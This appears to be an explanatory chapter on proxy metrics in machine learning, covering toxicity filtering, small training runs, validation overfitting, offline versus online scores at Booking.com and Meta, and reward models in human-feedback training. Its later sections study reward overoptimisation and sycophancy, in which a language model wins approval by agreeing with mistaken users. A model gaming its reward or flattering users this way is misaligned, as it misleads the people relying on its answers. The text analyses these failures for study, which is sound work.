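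Stricter filters made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to use the same model to moderate comments. The researchers had trained each model further on examples for the recognition tasks before testing it, but this extra training did not make up for what the filter had removed. Removing the *least* toxic documents instead gave the best results on every recognition test.

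The filter also affected ordinary question answering. The table compares it with a filter for text quality on the same data.

| What the filter removed | Data left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, mildest threshold | 98% | +0.2 |
| Most toxic, strictest threshold | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |
| Lowest quality, mildest threshold | 91% | +2.5 |
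| Lowest quality, strictest threshold | 46% | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 |

The loss from toxicity filtering can't be due only to having less data, a possibility Longpre and colleagues raise, because the strictest quality filter removed more than half the data and the average score still rose slightly. A more likely reason is that toxic documents are often well written. Books, for example, had high quality scores but also contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Toxicity filters therefore remove some of the most useful text, which quality filters keep. Quality filtering made the models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to produce it.

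The reduction in toxic output may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the Perspective API both to filter the training data and to score the models' output. If the API misses a certain kind of insult, insults of that kind stay in the training data and go uncounted when the model repeats them. Human ratings of a sample of outputs would have provided a separate check.

### Small training runs as stand-ins for large ones

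Training a full-sized model on every candidate dataset would take too much computing power, so developers train small models and choose the dataset that produces the best one. *DataComp-LM* estimates that training its smallest model takes 26 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 3,700 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Across ten ways of preparing data, scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest size and 0.96 with scores at 1.4 billion parameters.

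These figures may be too reassuring, because the testbed used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that in companies, a data team chooses a dataset and another team then tunes the settings to suit it. A small run with fixed settings is therefore a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is how well each dataset performs with its own best settings.

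The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, mattered most. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on the *DataComp-LM* dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. At a lower learning rate, the original dataset gave better results, both in prediction error and on five benchmarks. A slightly higher rate reversed the order, though a practitioner might reasonably choose either rate.

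They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), v the gradient of the loss on validation data, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes its curvature. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

change in validation loss ≈ −η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

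The first term measures how well the training data move the model in the direction that the validation data require. The second measures how much the step loses by overshooting. At a tiny learning rate the second term, which is proportional to η², is negligible, so the first term, alignment, determines which dataset looks better. At ordinary rates the second term can outweigh the first.

For example, suppose dataset A has an alignment (v · g) of 3 and a curvature term (gᵀHg) of 10, while dataset B has 2 and 2. At η = 0.1, A reduces the loss by 0.25 and B by 0.19. At η = 0.4, A reduces it by 0.40 and B by 0.64. The order changes at η = 0.25.

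Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The resulting models perform poorly, but they are only needed to rank the datasets. The researchers tested this on 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, filtering and deduplication, and tuned the larger models separately for each. They compared the small and large models' rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates. With a tiny rate, it was above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

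That is a large improvement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, more than a fifth of all pairs of datasets are in the wrong order at a rank correlation of 0.75, and about a tenth still are at 0.95. Most of those pairs will be close, so the wrong choice will make little difference. A team can reduce the risk further by testing its few top-ranked datasets, rather than only the first, in a larger trial.

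The one-step argument explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that the ranking at a tiny learning rate is the right one. In the example above, A wins at tiny rates, but if each dataset gets its own best rate, B reduces the loss by 1.0 and A by only 0.45. The case for the remedy therefore depends on the experiments and on Wang and colleagues' proof for random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. The experiments included more than 20,000 training runs, but the largest models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on each document only once. The remedy might work less well for much larger models, or for developers who repeat scarce data several times.

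Even a perfect ranking at this stage might not identify the best dataset for the finished product, because developers then fine-tune the model on examples of its intended tasks. *No Second Run* compares 23 saved versions of one model before and after brief fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 among 13 versions from early in training, but only 0.44 among 10 later ones. Among the early versions, the top scorer before fine-tuning came third afterwards, and the one in sixth place came first. The developers fine-tuned each version only once, so some of the changes in order may be chance. The versions also came from a single training run, so the comparison does not show how often fine-tuning would change the choice between two datasets. A team could check this effect on its own candidate datasets by fine-tuning each small model before comparing them.

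## Tuning and selecting models on offline scores

Once a team has its training data, engineers tune the model. They change a setting, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, train the model again and score it on a *validation set*, labelled data they kept out of training. If the score rises, they keep the change, and then they try another. Automated searches can repeat this loop hundreds of times without anyone reading the model's predictions. A careful team also holds back a separate *test set* and uses it only to score the final choice.

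The setting with the best validation score may do worse in the application than expected. It may have scored well by chance on the validation examples, which is a form of overfitting, or the score may measure something that matters little in the application. Computing the same score on fresh data will reveal only the first problem.

### Luck on the validation set

Luck alone can make one setting look better than the rest, as in the earlier example of 200 equally good classifiers. Suppose a team tries 50 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 1,000 examples. The standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points, and the highest of 50 normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the settings' errors are independent, the best score will therefore be about 82.8% on average.

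With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the winner would appear to score only 80.9%. The overstatement also shrinks if the settings tend to get the same examples wrong, which is normal when a team scores them all on one validation set. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.75 between the settings' scores, the winner's apparent gain halves to about 1.4 points.

Luck does more damage when the team already has a good setting. Suppose the default is right 80% of the time and all 50 alternatives are right 79% of the time. With 1,000 test examples and independent errors, the best-scoring alternative will score about 81.9%. The team will replace the default about nine times in ten, losing a percentage point of accuracy each time. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that such losses are usually mild, but that in about 10% of cases the search picked a setting that did worse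 on new data than the default or the first one tried.

In theory, repeated tuning could do far more harm than picking a model that scored well by luck, because each new attempt can build on earlier scores. Someone with no model could submit 400 lists of random yes-or-no answers for the same 1,000 examples, and the best list would score about 55%. If they then reversed every list that scored below 50% and took a majority vote across all 400, the combined answers would score about 69%. They would still be right only half the time on new examples.

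### Competitions and rebuilt benchmarks

Competitions on the platform Kaggle are a good test of whether this happens in practice. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors can submit as often as the rules allow and see their public score each time. They see their private score, which decides the winner, only at the end. If they have overfitted the public part, their private scores will be lower than their public ones.

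*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. In the accuracy-scored competition with the most submissions (35,247), the two scores were almost identical even among the top 10%. In another, on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high. This gap is small but probably not due to chance, because with about 60,000 public and 139,000 private examples it is roughly four standard errors.

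Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but their data were unusual. One had a non-random split, one drew all its examples from seven people, and the other three had between 90 and 209 examples in the public or private part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. Competitors had good reason to avoid overfitting because they knew the private score would decide the prize. An engineer whose performance review depends on the validation score has less reason to be careful, so overfitting may be somewhat worse in companies than these results suggest.

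In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in two image benchmarks that researchers had used for about ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and annotator instructions. Every model did worse on the new images.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
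|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

A drop in accuracy can come from chance in the new sample, overfitting to the old test set, or a difference between the two sets of images. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point at most. The order of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the best model's lead over the older one grew from 12.8 to 22.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 26.4 to 28.2 on ImageNet. If overfitting had caused the drop beyond chance, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores.

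Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. They also say that better models are more robust, but this depends on the scale used to measure robustness. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the random features model nearly doubled.

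These results are reassuring for choosing between models, because a large test set can still rank them correctly after years of reuse. The test score is a much worse guide to how well the chosen model will perform. A company that had promised 83% accuracy based on the original ImageNet score would have delivered 72% on new images from the same source.

### Offline gains and business results at Booking.com

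In the image experiments, the original and new test sets both measured accuracy, the share of images that a model classified correctly. A company usually cares about something other than accuracy. In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez published lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com, which uses A/B tests to estimate how a model affects bookings, cancellations or requests for customer service.

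*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* compared offline and online gains for 23 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a new model and one that had already proved its value in an A/B test, according to the passages reproduced by Motohashi (2019) in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. The offline score was ROC AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for rankers, which averages a score of 1 when the right answer comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the offline gain and the gain in the business metric.

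With only 23 pairs, a standard calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26, so a useful relationship is still possible. Business effects are small and A/B tests measure them with a lot of noise, which brings the observed correlation closer to zero. If the true correlation were 0.5 and noise made up three-quarters of the variation in the A/B results, the expected observed correlation would be 0.25. The data therefore show that Booking.com could not use the size of an offline gain to forecast the size of the business gain, but they don't show that the two were unrelated.

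The models themselves were valuable. A blog summary of *150 successful machine learning models* notes that projects using machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects at the company. The weak relationship concerns further improvements to models that already worked.

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations, one of which is that the business value may be saturated. For example, predicting whether someone is travelling with children has limited value, and after years of work, existing models may already provide most of it.

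Another is that the groups of users available for testing become too small. Booking.com compares two models only on users for whom their outputs differ. In Motohashi's example, an old model is right 80% of the time, and a new one corrects half of the old model's mistakes but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases. The new model is right 85% of the time, but the two differ in only about 15% of cases, so the team needs nearly seven users to find one who can contribute to the test. As successive models agree more often, this number rises and real gains become harder to detect.

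The remaining explanations involve actual harm. Users may find very accurate predictions unsettling, which the paper calls an uncanny valley effect. Or the model may be too good at raising a proxy, such as clicks. One of Booking.com's models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the user was viewing. People clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical options made them less likely to book.

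A team needs to know which explanation applies because the remedies differ. If the value is saturated, the engineers should work on something else. The hotel recommender, however, needed a different target. Bernardi and colleagues found that changing the problem, for instance by predicting users' preferences from guest reviews instead of clicks, was often more effective than improving the model.

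### Where offline scores predicted online results

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline, they measured how accurately each recommender predicted ratings and how well it ranked items. They then let it recommend items over many rounds, retraining it on the responses, and recorded the average rating the simulated users gave.

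Both offline metrics predicted the average rating in all six environments, but past a certain point, better offline scores improved it only very slightly. This makes sense because a recommender only needs to find items that a user will like. If it already ranks those at the top, predicting the other ratings more precisely will not change what it recommends.

One exception was AutoRec, a neural recommender that barely beat random choice in the first round but quickly matched the best after learning from responses to its own recommendations. Another exception recommended the most popular items to everyone. Its offline ranking score was close to that of random choice, and it did no better than random online when users' tastes were fixed. It did much better when repeated exposure made people like a topic more, because it shifted users' tastes towards the items it promoted. Whether that counts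 as success depends on whether the goal is higher ratings or giving users what they originally wanted.

The simulations and the Booking.com results conflict less than a first reading may suggest. Krauth and colleagues compared recommenders that ranged from random guessing to nearly perfect, while Booking.com compared good models with slightly different ones. An offline score can separate bad models from good ones and still be useless for choosing between two good ones. Online performance was also easier to predict from offline scores in the simulations. The offline ratings came from a random sample of users and items, whereas a real company mostly has data on items that its previous system showed. The online outcome was also a rating, which most of the recommenders were trained to predict.

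Offline scores have also predicted online results well on a real shopping site. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*, a study from Amazon, compared 114 pairs of product-search rankers online by mixing each pair's results into one list and counting purchases. The best of 36 offline metrics agreed with the online test on the better ranker 97% of the time. That figure is probably a little high because it was the highest of the 36, and predicting which ranker will win is easier than predicting by how much. Even so, it is strong evidence that some offline metrics work well for some products.

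How well an offline metric works may depend on where the model sits in the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline metrics correlated more strongly with revenue in the pre-ranking stage of an advertising system, which narrows down the candidate ads, than in the earlier matching stage, which finds them. Matching uses several methods in parallel, so improving one may make little difference if the others would have found the same ads. At the online retailer OTTO, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) got a strong proxy for units sold by multiplying recall among the top 20 recommendations, a standard metric, by a new metric that predicted how often clicks led to purchases.

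Sometimes an offline gain disappears because of an engineering fault. Pinterest built new models to predict which ads would lead to a purchase or sign-up, and their offline error was 20–45% lower than that of the models in use. In live tests, advertisers' cost per purchase or sign-up stayed the same or rose slightly. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of Pinterest's own account, two faults contributed. Some inputs in production differed from those in the training data. The numerical summaries of the user and the ad, which the models compared, could also come from different versions of the model.

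Neither fault comes from the choice of metric, so designing a new one would not have fixed either. Before blaming the metric, engineers can record the inputs that the live model receives and compute the offline score on those. If the gain disappears there too, the problem is probably in the inputs.

### Meta's search-ranking agents

AI agents can now run the whole tuning loop. They can optimise an offline score much harder than a few engineers can, so the choice of score matters more. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improve the models behind its search suggestions. The agents propose changes, write the code, train the model, read the offline scores and decide what to keep. Engineers choose the objective, redirect the agents when progress stalls, review the final model and run the A/B test.

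The first version of the system optimised click AUPRC, which summarises how precisely a model predicts clicks across all levels of recall. But this metric gave too much weight to cases where people already knew which page they wanted. If someone opens the search bar every morning to visit the same page, their click is easy to predict, and predicting it more confidently does little to help them. The agents' offline gains did not reliably carry over to users.

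The engineers therefore gave the second version a different objective:

0.3 × click NE + 0.7 × downstream NE

NE, or normalised entropy, is a model's prediction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate, so lower is better. Click NE measures predictions of clicks, and downstream NE measures predictions of whether people go on to engage with the content they find. The engineers chose the weights because, in earlier experiments, improvements in downstream NE had matched online improvements more closely than improvements in click NE alone. With these weights, a change that worsens click NE by 0.001 but improves downstream NE by 0.002 improves the objective by 0.0011.

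In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas in the research literature and Meta's code, selected about seven changes, and wrote the code for each. The system trained the changed models in parallel, along with a *variance probe*, an extra run that shows how much scores vary from training noise alone. It kept a change only if the changed model beat the probe's score by at least 0.0005.

The table compares the two versions on the model that ranks suggestions before a user has typed anything.

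| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Click AUPRC | 0.3 click NE + 0.7 downstream NE |
| Candidates per round | 1 | About 7 |
| Candidates tested | 64 | 1,097 |
| Candidates kept | 10 (15.6%) | 325 (29.6%) |
| Malformed code edits | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Online result | Offline gains did not reliably carry over | Search volume up 0.23% (±0.15) |

The higher acceptance rate may not be due to the new objective, because the engineers also changed the instructions, the search budget and the agents' memory of past failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison. Even in a controlled comparison, a higher acceptance rate would not show that the new objective was a better proxy, because the rate also depends on how strict the acceptance criterion is.

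The threshold for accepting a change seems to have been fairly low. The engineers set it at the average difference they had seen in past variance probes. If those differences are normally distributed and their average size is 0.0005, a change with no effect will pass about 21% of the time, and a campaign of 1,097 such changes would produce about 230 acceptances. Some of the real candidates were harmful and so less likely to pass, so probably fewer than 230 of the 325 acceptances were luck, but luck could still account for a large share. In one case, the agents kept a change and reversed it only after 18 further experiments had shown that it made the model worse. Li and colleagues sensibly advise reading the 325 acceptances as search decisions.

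The total offline improvement is much harder to attribute to luck. The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388, a drop about 45 times the acceptance threshold. Overfitting to the evaluation data is possible after so many comparisons, but those data contained 131,072 examples for clicks and 55,234 for downstream engagement, well above the minimum Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

A real improvement in the objective may still have little effect on users. The two largest gains came from changes to how the model learned downstream engagement, and both reduced or removed *label smoothing* on the negative examples. This technique trains the model as if each case without engagement had a small chance of engagement, such as 2%. A suggestion with a true chance of 5% then gets a prediction of about 6.9%, and one with a true chance of 10% gets about 11.8%. Removing the smoothing corrects both predictions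 and improves NE, but it doesn't change which suggestion has the higher prediction. Meta's ranker combines several predictions, so correcting one could still change the final order. But part of the offline gain may have come from more accurate probabilities rather than better suggestions.

More searching would not have helped, since the agents found their best model well before the end of the 31-day campaign, which used about 360,000 GPU-hours.

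### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test lasting just over a week, the agents' final model raised search volume by 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. For a search system with more than a billion requests a day, even a 0.08% gain is worthwhile. This test is much better evidence than the offline scores, because the agents had no access to it while choosing changes. But it is one test of one model, so it can't establish how reliably the new objective predicts online results.

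The new model also made suggestions slower to appear. Neither part of the agents' objective included speed, so nothing in it penalised the delay. *150 successful machine learning models* reports that when Booking.com slowed its site on purpose, an increase of about 30% in response time reduced bookings per visitor by about 0.5%. In Meta's test, the change in search volume already includes any effect of the delay during that week, so a faster version of the same model might have done better. It does not include the effect on people who lose patience over several months.

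Search volume is a proxy too. People may search more because the suggestions are useful, or because the first suggestion they tapped was poor and they had to try again. Downstream engagement measures also moved in the right direction, which makes the second explanation less likely. But Li and colleagues call those changes only "directionally positive", even though downstream engagement had 70% of the weight in the objective. A longer test could check whether people using the new model kept coming back to search, and whether they needed fewer attempts to find what they wanted.

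## Training models on human approval

A written answer about someone's tax bill, unlike a search suggestion, doesn't get clicks that a team can count. Developers of language models therefore ask people to judge answers, then train the model to write answers that people would approve of. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Approval is a proxy for what the developers want, which is true and useful answers.

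### From comparisons to a reward model

Training usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The developers give it a prompt, have it write two answers and ask a person which is better. After thousands of such comparisons, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose, because nobody could judge every answer the language model writes during training.

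The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. A single score, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. For each comparison, the training penalty is ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is 0.31 if the answer the person chose leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty.

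Developers commonly use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model generates n answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each answer the language model generates, and an update to the language model makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

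Users of a finished product rarely compare two answers, but they may click thumbs up or thumbs down on one. Developers can turn these clicks into another reward signal or train the language model on them directly.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys two alternatives to a human judge. Another language model can make the comparisons, but then training inherits that model's blind spots. A program can also check the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code. Flattery has no effect on a unit test, but checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. The survey argues that all these signals share a weakness, because each compresses many qualities into one score, and very different answers can get the same score.

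### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from OpenAI, was the first systematic measurement of what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly against a reward model. Measuring true quality throughout would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on nine-tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

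They measured optimisation by the distance d between the optimised model and the original. This is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n, it follows from n alone:

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

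In both, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. In a hypothetical best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5.

| Candidates (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

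The peak is very flat. With ten candidates, the gain is already 72% of its maximum, and with 60,000 it is only 7% below that maximum. With these values, a team would run out of computing power long before it lost the gain. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because the change accumulates in the model and training can continue. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the second curve, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4.

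The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

However, distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit on d that suits one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

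Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training a reward model four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training it once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the language model had little effect on the distance at which the gold score peaked, though only two sizes were compared. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better.

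The researchers also predicted the effect of stopping k times to collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same each time, the reinforcement-learning curve gains βd ln k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.9 at d = 2.7, more than doubling the original peak. This is probably too optimistic, because dividing training into short stages relies on the part of the curve near d = 0, where the researchers think their formula fails. They did not test the prediction.

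The main limit of the study is that its "true" reward was itself a model. The curves measure how far the proxy departs from this gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgment. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, proxies trained on its labels would too. Optimisation would then make the answers longer and raise the gold score, so real quality could start to fall before the measured peak. The gold model may also misjudge the odd answers that appear late in optimisation, which could exaggerate the fall or hide it. The rise and fall may well carry over to human judges, but a team can't use these curves to predict where the peak will be.

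### Diminishing returns from more comparisons

The OpenAI study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

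Here K is the divergence (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess is that its quality is average. The team can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows no faster than √(2 ln m).

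Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, more optimisation cannot raise the bound. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so with ten times as many comparisons, it is worth choosing from about ten times as many candidates.

The simplified case ignores a reward model's main strength, its ability to generalise from the answers in its data to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule on real language models, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the best gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root.

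Either way, the returns diminish quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds about 13% less than going from 600 to 6,000, even though it takes ten times as many new comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the labels, so that about a third differed from the judge's real preference. The curve kept its shape but fitted a little less well.

They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts, and collecting many more judgements on the same few prompts might help less. As in the OpenAI study, no people took part, so extra comparisons could only bring the proxy closer to another model's preferences.

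### Accuracy as a stand-in for a good reward model

Few teams have the resources to train a language model against every reward model they are considering, so they usually compare the reward models by accuracy, which is how often each one gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy is also a proxy, because the teams' goal is a good language model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it chooses between answers. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as facts, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

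They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight comparable ones | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A ninth, less accurate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three poor ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
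| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Among the eight comparable reward models, benchmark scores differed by 13 points, but the language models trained with them all scored near 60. The least accurate of the eight produced the best result (60.7), and the most accurate produced 59.8. Gaps that small may be due to chance. The benchmark was useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among the decent ones. Offline scores had a similar limitation at Booking.com, where the models were already good and better scores did not predict better business results.

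More surprisingly, the three reward models in the bottom row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet training against them barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues had built these three on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas most of the others were built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model they were training. Both descend from the same base model, but that shared origin was not enough to make the training effective.

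Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the data and training method behind a leaderboard's top reward model to their own model, rather than simply download the reward model. The advice is sensible, although the evidence for it comes from three mismatched reward models and one language model. The gap still persisted when they reran the training with a weaker penalty for drifting.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

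Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. In the simplest kind of language model, with one adjustable number for each possible answer, an update pushes each answer up or down by an amount proportional to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the push on the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both reward models rank this pair correctly, but training is initially 50 times slower with the second.

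Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this toy case. It would not help if the reward model already used a wide range of scores, but most of that range covered answers that the language model hardly ever writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the scores of the language model's likely answers have low variance, improvement must be slow, however accurate the reward model is. The paper's lower bound on the time needed scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

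Razin and colleagues also tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. It was 100% accurate, but the variance of its scores was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training with the sixth improved true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true scores directly.

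That advantage doesn't last, because with enough training against an imperfect reward model, true quality levels off earlier and may fall. The result therefore applies to short training runs, which are common because developers want to stop before quality falls.

After one pass through the data, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate and slow, so it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate ones. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

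Variance also depends on which language model is learning. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers that one language model tends to write, but almost identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. This may partly explain why the mismatched reward models did so badly in the *RewardBench 2* experiments. But high variance is not enough by itself. The least accurate of the four public reward models had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own scores without a matching rise in true quality.

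Best-of-n picks the top answer using only the order of the reward model's scores, so their spread is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the high correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. A team planning to use reinforcement learning can score a sample of answers from the model it will train and check both the order and the spread of the scores before training.

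### What people approve of

All these experiments used a model in place of people. Real human judgements also have faults, and the best-studied problem is *sycophancy*, in which a model wins approval in ways nobody wanted, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in human comparisons of answers. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features with 71% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted approval. People also favoured truthful answers,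 and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

An answer can't be truthful and also agree with a user who is mistaken, so Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a simulated user state each one. They compared answers that agreed with the user, brief corrections, and corrections with explanations. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the reward model's preference for agreement, because the agreeing answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections gave no details. The agreeing answers usually scored below the corrections with explanations, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

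Human judges also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and, unlike the imagined user, were not defending a belief of their own. Someone who holds the misconception might well be a worse judge.

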